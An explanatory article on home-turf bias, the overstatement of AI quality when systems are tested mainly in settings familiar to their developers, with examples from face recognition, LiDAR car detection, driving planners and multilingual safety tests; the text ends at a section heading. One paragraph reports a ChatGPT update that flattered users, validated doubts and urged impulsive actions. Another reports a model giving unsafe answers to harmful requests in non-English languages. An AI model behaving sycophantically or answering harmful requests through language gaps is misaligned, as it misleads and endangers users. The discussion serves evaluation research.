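# Home-turf bias: how testing AI in settings its developers know hides failures elsewhere

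## What home-turf bias is and how it hides failures

SiliconANGLE (2017) reported that Volvo first tested its cars' Large Animal Detection system on moose in Sweden. In Australia, the system struggled with kangaroos because a kangaroo in mid-hop looks further away than it is, then closer as it lands.

Home-turf bias is the overstatement of an AI system's quality that results from testing it mainly in settings familiar to its developers. A setting can be a place, a language, a workflow or a group of users. It is familiar if the developers know it and test in it. The bias matters because much depends on test results. Kaur (2026) notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that every major AI laboratory now publishes safety tests before it releases a model, and that regulators have begun to treat those tests as their main evidence.

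Home-turf bias occurs when a system does worse in unfamiliar settings than in familiar ones (a transfer gap) and the tests leave out or barely sample the settings where it does worse (a coverage gap). If the tests cover those settings, the developers know about the weakness and can fix it or warn about it. If the system works equally well everywhere, the test results are still accurate, even though the tests were too narrow.

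Volvo's system had the transfer gap, and testing on moose would never have shown it. *Volvo's driverless cars 'confused' by kangaroos* (BBC, 2017) cites a motorists' association's figure that kangaroos are involved in 80% of animal collisions in Australia. Starting with moose was sensible for a Swedish company, since drivers in Sweden hit about 20 a day (World Economic Forum, 2017). But in 2015 Volvo's engineers also began filming kangaroos at a collision hotspot, and they used the footage to build a kangaroo detector. The Swedish results overstated how well the system would work in Australia, and Volvo discovered this through its own tests.

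### What the research literature calls it

"Home-turf bias" is a descriptive name. The research literature speaks of external validity, distribution shift and coverage, which overlap but aren't synonyms.

External validity is the extent to which a finding holds beyond the study that produced it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) treats it as a question of which people, tasks and settings a result generalises to, and lists threats that include short artificial tasks and a heavy reliance on participants from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) calls for a connection between the test setting and the setting of use. That connection can break because the inputs change or because the same inputs become associated with different outcomes.

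Either change is a distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build or test a system and the data it meets in use. Machine-learning researchers commonly treat such shifts as a challenge for the model to overcome. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that the conditions of use also define what a test result is about. In its example, a driving system is designed for certain roads, speeds, weather and other conditions, together called its operational design domain. A safety record from one such domain is evidence about that domain, and extending the conclusion to other roads requires more evidence.

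A safety test can leave out a setting or a whole kind of harm. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, describes a "threat-model coverage gap" between the population a safety test was designed for and the population that gets the system. Gaikwad draws a parallel with pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate oxygen in the blood, which their makers calibrated mostly on light-skinned people. The calibration was sound for those people, but in 2020 researchers reported that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. Other researchers had documented the effect in 2005 without prompting a fix, so a coverage gap can persist after the failure it hid is discovered.

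### How developers' surroundings get into the tests

Developers don't need to hide anything for this to happen. Their surroundings enter the tests by at least five ordinary routes:

- Developers gather test data nearby, because that is the data they can get.
- Test authors write in their own language and take their own country's law and institutions for granted.
- Local people grade the answers and do the red teaming, which means deliberately probing a system for harmful or faulty behaviour before users meet it.
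- Staff try out their own product, in their own kind of work and on their own version of it.
- Existing users send the bug reports, so people whom the product serves too badly to keep, or has never reached, send none.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. A benchmark is a public, fixed collection of test cases with a rule for scoring them. Of these benchmarks, 12.3% took all their test items from readily accessible datasets, and another 27.0% took some of them that way. Only 17.1% used any random sampling. This is good evidence that convenience shapes tests, but weaker evidence of home-turf bias, since a readily accessible dataset can come from anywhere. The paper's example, which has nothing to do with geography, is a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its questions contain numbers that make for easy arithmetic, so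 a good score on them wouldn't predict how a model handles larger numbers.

Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025) examined 30 popular benchmarks in *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* and found that 29 were in English only. Four of the benchmark papers gave a country or region for the people who wrote or labelled the items, and it was always the United States, Canada or North America in general. DROP takes its reading passages from history articles and summaries of American football games. In BoolQ, the United States makes up 56% of the places named and the United Kingdom 9%.

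Kraft and colleagues couldn't establish whether this skew comes from test authors writing about what they know, because most of the papers disclose too little about who did the work. BoolQ's questions came from Google searches, so its skew probably has more to do with who was searching than with who was writing. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that when developers choose test tasks from records of real use, the tasks overwhelmingly reflect users in the United States and other Western countries. Such records cover only the people who already use a product, so drawing on them doesn't necessarily make a test less parochial.

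Tests that look neutral can also assume a particular culture. Oh and colleagues cite a finding that 28% of MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark, requires culture-specific knowledge. They also note that in Korea an email to a superior often opens with a seasonal greeting or a remark about the weather, which English-centric benchmarks rarely check for. Writing tests in more languages does not necessarily solve the problem. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2025) found that researchers had written or adapted a significant part of about half the non-English bias tests it surveyed, and critics say such researchers have limited familiarity with some of the biases.

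The few published accounts of who red-teams AI models are now a few years old, but they all describe testers who mostly lived in or had ties to Western countries. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) relied on 324 crowdworkers, all based in the United States, and about 50 of them produced roughly 80% of the attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) acknowledges that its outside experts typically had ties to English-speaking, Western countries. *STAR* (2024) recorded its participants' ethnicity, gender, age, religion and disability, but all of them lived in the United States, "for logistical reasons".

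Testing by a developer's own staff can miss faults that users encounter, as happened with Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code. In April 2026, the company explained a month of complaints about the product. One cause was a bug that made the assistant keep discarding its earlier reasoning once a session had sat idle for over an hour. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, internal use and tests did not at first reproduce the problems users described. An experiment running only inside the company made the bug harder to reproduce, and an unrelated change in how the product displayed its reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Users' reports eventually led the company to the fault, and it promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version.

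That episode ended well because the affected users could complain and Anthropic was listening. Gaikwad doubts that this works equally well for everyone. Public databases of AI incidents draw mostly on English-language news, so developers are less likely to hear about failures among people whom that news doesn't cover, however quickly they fix the failures they do hear about.

### The arithmetic

Suppose people use a system in several settings. Let $u_s$ be the share of use that falls in setting $s$, let $t_s$ be that setting's share of the test suite, and let $f_s$ be how often the system fails there. Then

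$$F_{\text{true}} = \sum_s u_s f_s, \qquad F_{\text{reported}} = \sum_s t_s f_s.$$

Both rates are weighted averages of the same failure rates. They differ only in the weights. Here is an invented example:

| Setting | Share of use | Share of test suite | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 60% | 95% | 1% |
| Less familiar | 30% | 4% | 4% |
| Unfamiliar | 10% | 1% | 12% |

The true failure rate is 0.6 + 1.2 + 1.2 = 3.0%. The reported rate is 0.95 + 0.16 + 0.12 = 1.23%. Even if every test in this suite were well made and honestly scored, the reported rate would still understate failures by a factor of about 2.4.

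Subtracting one formula from the other shows why the bias needs both gaps:

$$F_{\text{reported}} - F_{\text{true}} = \sum_s (t_s - u_s)\, f_s.$$

If the suite matches real use, every bracket is zero. If the system fails equally often everywhere, the brackets cancel because both sets of shares add up to one. The difference can also be positive, as when a red team spends most of its time on the hardest settings and reports more failures than users encounter. This is fine because the red team is trying to find failures, not estimate a rate. A suite has home-turf bias only if it gives extra weight to settings where the system does well.

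The test suite also gives a wrong picture of where failures happen. In the example, 30 of 1,000 real uses go wrong, and only 6 of those are in the familiar setting. About 12 of 1,000 test cases go wrong, and between 9 and 10 of those are in the familiar setting. An engineer who works through the failed tests will therefore spend most of their time on failures in the familiar setting, which make up only a fifth of the failures users run into.

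Home-turf bias also affects which fixes developers choose. Suppose the engineers halve the failure rate in the familiar setting and change nothing else. The reported rate falls by 39%, to about 0.76%, while the true rate falls by 10%, to 2.7%. If they halve the failure rate in the unfamiliar setting instead, the true rate falls by 20% but the reported rate by only 5%. The second fix prevents twice as many failures but lowers the reported rate only about an eighth as much. A team that chooses fixes by their effect on the score will choose the first, and the reported rate will then understate the true rate by a factor of 3.6, up from 2.4.

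The example exaggerates the pull, since real teams look at more than one number, but the pull exists. Bean and colleagues write that benchmarks help determine which improvements count as useful and set the direction of research. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that a skewed benchmark rewards models for skewed output.

Running the suite again doesn't help. It will keep returning something near 1.23%, which makes it a reliable test of the wrong mixture; *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes the same point when it calls reliability necessary but insufficient. A bigger suite with the same proportions gives the same misleading average with a smaller margin of error. What does help is to break the result down by setting and then weight each failure rate by its share of use. That takes enough cases in each setting, though, and here a suite of 1,000 has only 10 from the unfamiliar one. The chance that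 none of the 10 fails is $0.88^{10}$, or about 28%. In that event the breakdown shows a perfect record in the worst setting, and even the correctly weighted total comes out at 1.8%, assuming the other two settings come out exactly at their true rates. (How little a clean result on a small sample can establish is a statistical subject of its own.)

Averages can also hide a transfer gap within a single image. *ShadowTransfer* (2026), a benchmark for detecting shadows in overhead images, holds out one of three American cities (Chicago, Miami or Phoenix) at a time and tests on it. The drop in performance was 24 times as large on shadows as on the background. If background fills most of an image, a score averaged over all its pixels will barely reflect that the system has become worse at detecting shadows.

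Two complications make real cases messier than the table. One is that the formula takes $f_s$ as given, so that only the mixture of settings changes between test and use. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) splits a change in average performance into two parts:

$$L_{\text{new},\text{new}} - L_{\text{old},\text{old}} = \underbrace{(L_{\text{new},\text{old}} - L_{\text{old},\text{old}})}_{\text{different mix of cases}} + \underbrace{(L_{\text{new},\text{new}} - L_{\text{new},\text{old}})}_{\text{different outcomes for the same case}}$$

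Here $L$ is the average penalty for errors. Its first label marks the setting that supplies the mix of cases, and its second marks the setting that supplies the link between cases and outcomes. If only the first part matters, a developer with enough varied data at home can reweight it to get a fair estimate for the new place. If the second part is large, reweighting fails. Two patients with identical records may have different chances of falling ill in two hospitals, and someone has to measure outcomes in the second hospital to find that out, because reweighting the first hospital's records can't reveal it.

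Developers also don't know the true shares $u_s$. For open-ended conversation, *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* questions whether past chats alone can identify what users will type next, since that depends on the interface, the model's replies and what people choose to do. The shares change over time as well. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much even a year earlier. A test suite that matched real use one year can therefore have a coverage gap the next, even if the suite hasn't changed.

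### Rival explanations

When a system scores well at home but fails elsewhere, there are three possible explanations besides home-turf bias. The other setting may be harder for every system, whoever built it. Less data may exist for that setting, in which case a developer who lived there would also have run short. Or the software may have been faulty everywhere, and the fault happened to be noticed away from home.

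These explanations weaken the diagnosis to different degrees. If a setting is harder for everyone, or short of data for everyone, a test suite that leaves it out still overstates the system's quality, and the arithmetic above still holds. But it no longer follows that developers from elsewhere would have built something better. If the software was faulty everywhere, there is no transfer gap, so the case isn't one of home-turf bias.

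A crossover comparison, which tests two systems from two places in both places, controls fairly well for difficulty. If each system does better at home, difficulty alone can't be the reason, because a harder place would be harder for both. *AI Sees Your Location, But With A Bias Toward The Wealthy World* (2025) tested how well models that read images recognise 111 cities in 43 countries. It suggests that lopsided training data may explain the uneven results, but it did not test that. It proposes a similar comparison of models from China and the United States on Chinese cities. Even a clear win for the Chinese models would only partly settle whether training data is the cause, since their developers would presumably have had more Chinese photographs to train on, which is a difference in both data and surroundings.

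A new setting sometimes changes several things at once. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) considers a model that outlines lesions in brain scans and does worse at a new hospital. The scanners may differ, or the patients, or the radiologists who mark the correct answers. If the radiologists differ, the model may be scoring lower only because they mark lesions differently. The paper uses Shapley values to divide the drop between scanners and marking. This method from game theory averages each cause's contribution over every order in which the causes could be introduced.

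Most studies can't separate the causes this clearly. Gaikwad gave an open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 75 harmful requests in six languages. In English it gave no unsafe answers. In Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog it gave 35 in 375 attempts, or 9.3%. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 800 tries, but Gaikwad acknowledges that the experiment can't show how much of it comes from machine translation, errors by the program that judged the answers, the model's limited exposure to these languages, or cultural framing. Gaikwad also had to drop a group of requests for copyrighted text, where weak language skills made the model look safer. It would reproduce song lyrics in English but not in Yoruba, only because it couldn't write fluent Yoruba lyrics.

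OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update to ChatGPT illustrates the third explanation. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Before the launch, the company's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model behaved well in familiar settings and badly in others, although the company's trust in familiar measures and existing users resembles home-turf bias. None of its pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy, so they would have missed the problem even with a perfect mixture of countries, languages and users.

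## Face recognition software built in East Asia and in the West

In 2011, researchers published a comparison of how face recognition algorithms from East Asia and the West performed on faces from both groups. They used tests run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. Developers send NIST finished software, and NIST chooses the photographs to run it on, so no developer can pick faces that suit its product.

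### Scores, thresholds and errors

Face recognition software turns each photograph into a list of numbers and compares two lists to produce a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold chosen by the system's owner, the system treats the two photographs as showing the same person. A false match occurs when photographs of two different people score at or above the threshold, and a false non-match occurs when two photographs of the same person score below it. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

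At a locked phone or a border gate, a false non-match usually means the user has to try again, while a false match lets an imposter through. When police search for a face in a database, a false match can lead them to accuse the wrong person. Most systems apply the same similarity threshold to everybody. If the software gives pairs of strangers from one group higher similarity scores than pairs from another, the first group will have more false matches.

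### The 2011 crossover

People recognise faces of their own race more accurately than other faces, mostly because of which faces they have seen since infancy. Phillips, Jiang and colleagues (2011), in *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms*, asked whether software has the same weakness. They took 13 algorithms from a 2006 NIST competition, five from East Asia (two from China, two from Japan and one from Korea) and eight from the West (four from Germany, two from France and two from the United States).

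They then pooled the algorithms by region. Each algorithm scores on its own scale, so they subtracted the algorithm's median from its scores, divided by a measure of their spread, and added up the results. Pooling reduces the effect of any single algorithm's quirks, but it also hides how many of the algorithms followed the pattern of their pool.

In the first experiment, both pools compared pairs of photographs of people aged 18 to 35, one taken in controlled lighting, as in a studio, and the other in uncontrolled lighting, as in a corridor. Of the 205,114 East Asian pairs, 4,858 showed the same person twice, as did 13,812 of the 3,359,404 Caucasian pairs. At the low false-match rates that most security systems need, the Western pool was more accurate on Caucasian faces than on East Asian ones, and the East Asian pool showed the reverse.

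The second experiment measured accuracy across all thresholds using AUROC, the chance that an algorithm scores a random pair of photographs of one person higher than a random pair showing two people (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). There was no crossover this time, as both pools did better on Caucasian faces, though the gap was far larger for the Western pool. The experiment used only 40 pairs from each group, but it controlled better for sex and age. The first experiment matters more for security systems, because AUROC also counts thresholds too lax for any such system to use.

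Phillips and colleagues also showed the 80 pairs to 26 students. Caucasian students did substantially better on Caucasian faces, and East Asian students did slightly better on East Asian ones. Neither set was significantly harder for the students as a whole, and their accuracy differed less between the two sets than the algorithms' did.

To see what a crossover rules out, suppose that accuracy depends on how good the algorithm is, how easy the faces are, and any special fit between the two:

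$$y_{a,g} = q_a + e_g + h_{a,g}$$

Here $q_a$ is the quality of algorithm $a$, $e_g$ is the ease of faces from group $g$, and $h_{a,g}$ is the special fit, which includes any home advantage. Now take the Western pool's gap between Caucasian ($C$) and East Asian ($A$) faces and subtract the East Asian pool's gap. Quality and ease both cancel:

$$(y_{W,C} - y_{W,A}) - (y_{E,C} - y_{E,A}) = (h_{W,C} - h_{W,A}) - (h_{E,C} - h_{E,A})$$

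The result was positive in both experiments. It would have been zero if East Asian faces were simply harder for every algorithm, because both pools would then have lost the same amount of accuracy on them.

The second experiment is weaker evidence because, without a crossover, which algorithm has the bigger gap can depend on the scale. Suppose one algorithm's error rate rises from 10% to 20% between two groups, and another's rises from 1% to 2.5%. The first has the bigger gap in percentage points, but the second has the bigger ratio. A crossover avoids this problem because, if one algorithm does better on Caucasian faces and the other on East Asian faces, the harder group differs between them on any scale.

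### Chinese algorithms in NIST's 2019 study

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, looked for demographic differences on a much larger scale. They ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, drawn from US police, visa, immigration and border records. False non-match rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three, while false match rates often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100.

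For the international part of the study, the researchers chose 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration and used country of birth as a rough proxy for race. Each of 126 algorithms made 195 billion comparisons between photographs of different people. They set each algorithm's threshold on US police photographs of white men, to allow one false match in about 33,000 comparisons. At those thresholds, false-match rates were generally lowest for people born in Eastern Europe and highest for people born in East Africa, West Africa and East Asia. But some algorithms from China had low rates for East Asian faces, sometimes lower than for Caucasian faces.

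The published heat maps show how large this exception could be. The table compares an algorithm from Imperial College London with one from the Shanghai company Yitu. Each figure is for pairs of different men aged 35 to 50 who were born in the same country.

| Country of birth | Imperial: one false match in | Yitu: one false match in |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 30,000 | 31,000 |
| China | 980 | 34,000 |
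| Japan | 1,100 | 7,200 |
| Philippines | 780 | 3,400 |
| Vietnam | 680 | 9,100 |
| Nigeria | 2,100 | 9,100 |
| Somalia | 150 | 400 |

A buyer who trusted the threshold for Imperial's algorithm would get about 34 times as many false matches among Chinese men as expected. With Yitu's algorithm, they would get roughly the expected number.

NIST chose the thresholds to give every algorithm the same false-match rate on white men, so the nearly identical Polish figures don't show that the algorithms are equally good on European faces. If Yitu's software were worse on those faces, the weakness would appear mainly as false non-matches.

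The rest of the table is better evidence of a home advantage. Yitu's false-match rate was lower than Imperial's in every country outside Europe, so some of its lead may reflect better software. But its lead was largest in China, where its rate was 35 times lower, compared with about 3 to 13 times lower in the other non-European countries in the table. Yitu's rate was also ten times as high for Filipino men as for Chinese men, while Imperial's rates for those two groups were similar.

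Grother and colleagues found that algorithms from six other Chinese developers, including Megvii, Hikvision and Dahua, had much lower false-match rates on East Asian faces. For another Chinese developer, Star Hybrid, the reduction appeared only in comparisons involving photographs of Chinese people.

### The differences now

Large differences remain. *Face Recognition* (Grother, June 2026) presents results for men aged 20 to 35 from a newer algorithm by the Slovak company Innovatrics. At a single threshold, the algorithm falsely matched two Polish men about once in 24,000 comparisons, but two Vietnamese men once in 1,600 and two Ghanaian men once in 1,550, or about 15 times as often. These results can't show whether the field has improved since 2019, because the algorithm and the age group differ from those in the table.

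Gaps can be even larger when the software searches a database. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, gives an example in which searches for East Asian women produced false matches about 200 times as often as searches for Eastern European women. In another example, the rate for East Asian women was at most three times as high. Part of the 200-fold gap arises because the database included 94,115 East Asian women but only 27,994 Eastern European women, and a larger group creates more chances of a false match. If false matches come mainly from women of the same region, adjusting for this imbalance still leaves a roughly 60-fold gap.

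It is unclear whether the developer's region still predicts these differences. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, whose results table dates from March 2025, gives each algorithm's false-match rate for East Asian faces as a multiple of its rate for Eastern European faces. But it doesn't group the algorithms by the developer's country, so the clearest evidence is still from 2019. A new comparison could include more home regions. According to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, developers from Vietnam and India were among those that submitted software in March 2026. Software from Vietnam would be a particularly useful test because false-match rates for Vietnamese faces have been so high.

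### What the developer's region stands in for

The 2011 crossover doesn't show why the developers' location matters. Training data is the obvious candidate, but neither study observed it. Developers gave NIST working programs without the data used to train them.

All the developers in Phillips and colleagues' pools had taken part in an earlier competition whose faces were 70% Caucasian and 22% East Asian. They probably all used its training faces, and the East Asian teams may have added more East Asian faces of their own. That would explain why both pools did better on Caucasian faces in the second experiment, and why the Western pool had the larger advantage.

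Yitu's case fits this account too. The company told a meeting in London in 2017 that its training data included about a billion photographs of Chinese nationals. But Grother and colleagues didn't know whether that was all of its data, and they did not try to establish causes.

Other results from 2019 show that a developer's location is only a rough guide to how its software performs on different groups. Algorithms from two Chinese companies, Deepglint and SenseTime, had raised false-match rates for faces from across East Asia. (Grother and colleagues name another company, Alphaface, as an example of both patterns.) The few algorithms they believed came from India and Bangladesh showed no home advantage on South Asian faces. In database searches, some algorithms had no detectable difference in false-match rates between groups. One was from Idemia, a French company that has publicly described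 how it achieved this. A developer therefore doesn't need to be based near a group of people to serve it well.

Neither study shows what the developers' tests contained, so those tests may not have had a coverage gap, even if training data explains the transfer gap. A Western developer might have tested on plenty of East Asian faces, seen the high false-match rate and released the software anyway.

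Ordinary tests could easily have missed the problem. Evaluators have often measured false matches by pairing strangers at random, which mostly produces pairs of people who look nothing alike. For the Imperial algorithm, Grother and colleagues found that pairing people of the same sex, age group and country of birth raised the false-match rate more than tenfold in every country. Random pairing produces few such pairs, yet a sensible imposter would choose a stolen passport whose owner looks similar.

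Developers also had little reason to look for the problem, because their main incentive in NIST's tests was to reduce false non-matches. But since 2017, NIST has given developers of one-to-one matching software their results by demographic group. A developer that took part after that could see its own gap, so if the gap persisted, the reason was no longer that it was hidden from the developer.

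## Driving software trained in one country and tested in another

NIST never saw the photographs that developers used to train their face recognition software. Researchers who study driving software can often avoid this problem because they work with public recordings of human driving. They can train a program themselves on recordings from one place and test it on recordings from another.

### Typical cars in Germany and the United States

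Many self-driving cars carry LiDAR, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and measures the distance to whatever they hit, producing a cloud of points. A program called a 3D object detector searches the cloud for cars and draws a box around each one to show its position, direction, height, width and length.

In the 2010s, researchers mostly measured progress in 3D detection on KITTI, a dataset recorded in and around Karlsruhe, Germany, in daylight and clear weather. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained detectors separately on KITTI and four newer datasets, then tested each trained version on all five. The table gives some of their results for a detector called PointRCNN, on cars within 30 metres and in full view. The scores are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses cars or reports cars that aren't there.

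| Trained on | Tested on KITTI (Germany) | Tested on Lyft (California) | Tested on Waymo (California and Arizona) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 82.5 | 51.8 | 11.9 |
| Lyft | 39.4 | 87.3 | 64.7 |
| Waymo | 13.1 | 74.5 | 85.3 |

As in face recognition, software trained on either KITTI or Waymo did better on that dataset than on the other, so the gap can't be explained by one dataset being harder. Accuracy fell much less when software trained on one of the two American datasets was tested on the other.

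The detectors trained elsewhere had mostly found the German cars, placing their boxes roughly in the right place but making them the wrong size. A detection counts as correct only if the volume shared by the detector's box and the true box is at least 70% of the volume they cover together. When Wang and colleagues lowered that threshold to 40%, detectors trained on the other datasets did about as well on KITTI as the one trained on it.

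LiDAR sees only the side of a car that faces it. If the sensor is behind a car, the detector has to guess the car's length from the cars it has met before, and those came from one region. According to the sales figures that Wang and colleagues collected, the average car sold in the United States is 1.75 m high, 1.93 m wide and 5.15 m long, while the German averages are 1.49, 1.79 and 4.40 m. Suppose a detector draws a box of average German size exactly in the middle of an average American car. The overlap is

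$$\frac{1.49 \times 1.79 \times 4.40}{1.75 \times 1.93 \times 5.15} \approx \frac{11.7}{17.4} \approx 0.67,$$

which counts as a miss, even though the position is perfect.

The datasets also differ in their sensors, weather and scenery, any of which could have hurt the detectors. To isolate the effect of car size, Wang and colleagues gave every detected car its true dimensions without changing its position or direction. The KITTI detector's score on Waymo rose from 11.9 to 77.1, so the other differences can explain little of its original low score.

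That check requires knowing the answers in advance, so they also tried corrections that a developer could use in practice. In one, they resized the cars in the German recordings so that their average size matched the new region's, then briefly retrained the detector. They took the new region's average from either the new dataset or sales figures. In another, they retrained the detector on ten labelled scenes from the new dataset.

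| KITTI detector tested on | No correction | Resized using sales figures | Resized using dataset averages | Ten local scenes | Detector trained there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse (Miami, Pittsburgh) | 27.7 | 32.8 | 48.2 | 49.2 | 57.8 |
| nuScenes (Boston, Singapore) | 13.3 | 24.4 | 23.9 | 21.7 | 38.1 |
| Lyft | 51.8 | 69.9 | 73.3 | 78.1 | 87.3 |
| Waymo | 11.9 | 22.8 | 53.3 | 70.9 | 85.3 |

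Correcting the detector with just three numbers (the differences in average height, width and length) therefore recovered more than half of the loss on Argoverse, Lyft and Waymo, and a bit less than half on nuScenes. Adding the differences to the finished boxes without retraining was even simpler, but it often made the results worse. The detector already adjusts slightly to the sizes it detects, so adding the whole difference overshoots.

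Sales figures worked much less well on Waymo, probably because Waymo's dataset labels all kinds of vehicles as cars. Its average "car" is 49 cm wider than KITTI's, while the widths from sales figures differ by only 14 cm. Some of the apparent gap between Germany and America therefore comes from how the datasets define a car.

This is about the simplest way home-turf bias can arise. The detector learned something that is true of cars around Karlsruhe but not of cars in America. Further testing on KITTI would not have revealed the problem, because the same assumption makes the detector more accurate on that data.

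### Scoring a planned path

Driving software has to plan a path as well as detect other cars. An end-to-end planner takes in camera images, sometimes with other sensor data, and outputs the path the car should follow over the next few seconds. Researchers often test planners on nuScenes, a dataset of about 1,000 short scenes from Boston and Singapore, and usually report two measures.

The first, called L2, is the average distance between the planned path and the path that the human driver actually took:

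$$\text{L2} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t \rVert$$

Here $p_t$ is the human driver's position at moment $t$, $\hat{p}_t$ is the planned position, and $T$ is the number of moments compared. The second measure is the collision rate, the percentage of planned paths that would run into another road user.

Both measures have a serious weakness because the planner never drives the car. After each plan, the recording continues with the car wherever the human driver took it, so a small mistake can't grow into a large one. Other road users don't react to the plan either. A collision rate of 0.5% is therefore not the rate at which the car would crash if the planner were driving. L2 also penalises a safe path if the human chose another, and rewards a planner for guessing that the car will carry on as before. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) cites an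 earlier finding that a model with no visual input, only data on the car's own motion, performs well on nuScenes.

### From Boston to Singapore

In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained SparseDrive, a research planner, on only the Boston part of nuScenes, then tested it in Boston and three districts of Singapore. They also tried a method that adjusts the planner while it is in use.

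| Place | L2 | Collision rate | L2 with adjustment | Collision rate with adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | 0.01% | – | – |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 0.51% | 1.25 m | 0.47% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.45% | 0.90 m | 0.25% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.10% | 0.98 m | 0.06% |

The planned paths were about twice as far from the human driver's in Singapore as in Boston. Collision rates in Singapore were 10 to 51 times the Boston rate, but a few collisions could change those ratios a lot. The whole nuScenes validation set, which covers both cities, has about 6,000 samples. If the home score came from Boston's share of it, a home collision rate of 0.01% amounts to less than one colliding plan. The differences in percentage points are more reliable.

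People drive on opposite sides of the road in Boston and Singapore, which must account for some of the loss. But that can't explain why the collision rate in Holland Village was five times the rate in Queenstown, since both districts are in Singapore.

The adjustment method changes only 7,680 of SparseDrive's 86 million parameters and needs no labelled data. It pushes the planner towards more confident detections. It also compares the car's current position with the planner's earlier prediction of it, and discards any change that increases the difference. Fang and colleagues found that the method recovered 10% to 36% of the lost path accuracy and reversed 8% to 46% of the increase in collisions.

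Even this partial recovery may overstate how well the method works. In a replayed recording, the car follows the path a human driver took in Singapore, so each comparison gives the planner a little information about how people drive there. A car driving itself would compare its plans with its own movements, which would not provide that information.

Singapore is probably not just a harder place to drive. *ExpertAD* (2025), which also trained planners in each city and tested them in the other, describes Boston's road conditions as more challenging. *CityGen* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because it held the test city fixed. It tested two versions of a planner called UniAD in Boston, one trained only on Singapore and one trained on both cities. The Singapore-only version had an L2 error of 1.045 m, against 0.871 m for the other, and a collision rate of 0.442%, against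 0.373%. The loss was far larger for a separate program that draws a top-down map of the scene, whose score fell from 76.0 to 43.5.

Both versions were tested in Boston, so the city's difficulty can't explain those gaps. The amount of training data might explain some of them, because the version trained on both cities had 28,130 samples and the version trained only on Singapore had 12,435.

### Why the standard test misses the loss

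Qian and colleagues ran their comparison because the standard nuScenes protocol puts scenes from both cities in training and in testing. Every planner tested this way has already learned from the city it is tested in. Its score would be the same whether it drove just as well in a third city or failed there.

This coverage gap is easy to overlook because the test set spans two continents and includes driving on both the left and the right. But the planner has already seen every city in it, and adding a third city to both training and testing wouldn't change that.

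The same problem exists at the scale of a single street. NAVSIM, another common test for planners, uses recordings from Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. Poh and colleagues found that 89.6% of its test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene. They redrew the split so that training and test scenes come from different parts of each city. They then trained one version of each planner on the old split and another on the new one, and compared them on 7,941 scenes that neither version had trained on. NAVSIM scores a plan from 0 to 100 for safety, progress and comfort. The three planners that use cameras scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower when trained on the new split. A fourth planner, which has no sensors and so can't recognise a place, scored 1.5 points lower.

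The planners had apparently memorized streets from their training data. For DiffusionDrive, one of the planners, the gap was 6.9 points in places where a training drive in the old split had passed the same spot in the same direction, and 0.7 points elsewhere. Planners trained on the old split could also draw roads that were out of view of every camera.

nuScenes has a similar overlap, of about 85% by an earlier estimate that Poh and colleagues cite. If Fang and colleagues used its standard split, some of SparseDrive's advantage in Boston may come from knowing particular Boston streets rather than from knowing how people drive in Boston. The planner would then lose part of that advantage on the other side of town.

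Poh and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from the training data to test the effect of leaving out a whole city. DiffusionDrive and another planner each lost about 11 points on Pittsburgh scenes and less than one point in the other cities. The planner without sensors lost 3.3 points. Cars in Pittsburgh drive on the same side of the road as in Boston and Las Vegas, which stayed in the training data, so planners' scores can drop substantially in a new city even when the side of the road doesn't change.

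An earlier group removed Pittsburgh in the same way but saw no drop, and concluded that planners probably don't rely on remembered locations. That group tested a different planner, DrivoR, on a benchmark that includes computer-rendered views from positions off the recorded route. Poh and colleagues did find a loss for DrivoR with their own split, but only on recorded scenes. It is still unclear whether remembered streets matter once the car leaves the recorded route.

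### Adapting a planner to a new city

Developers can fix a planner that does badly in a new city by recording people driving there and retraining it on the recordings. This is slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to use less local data.

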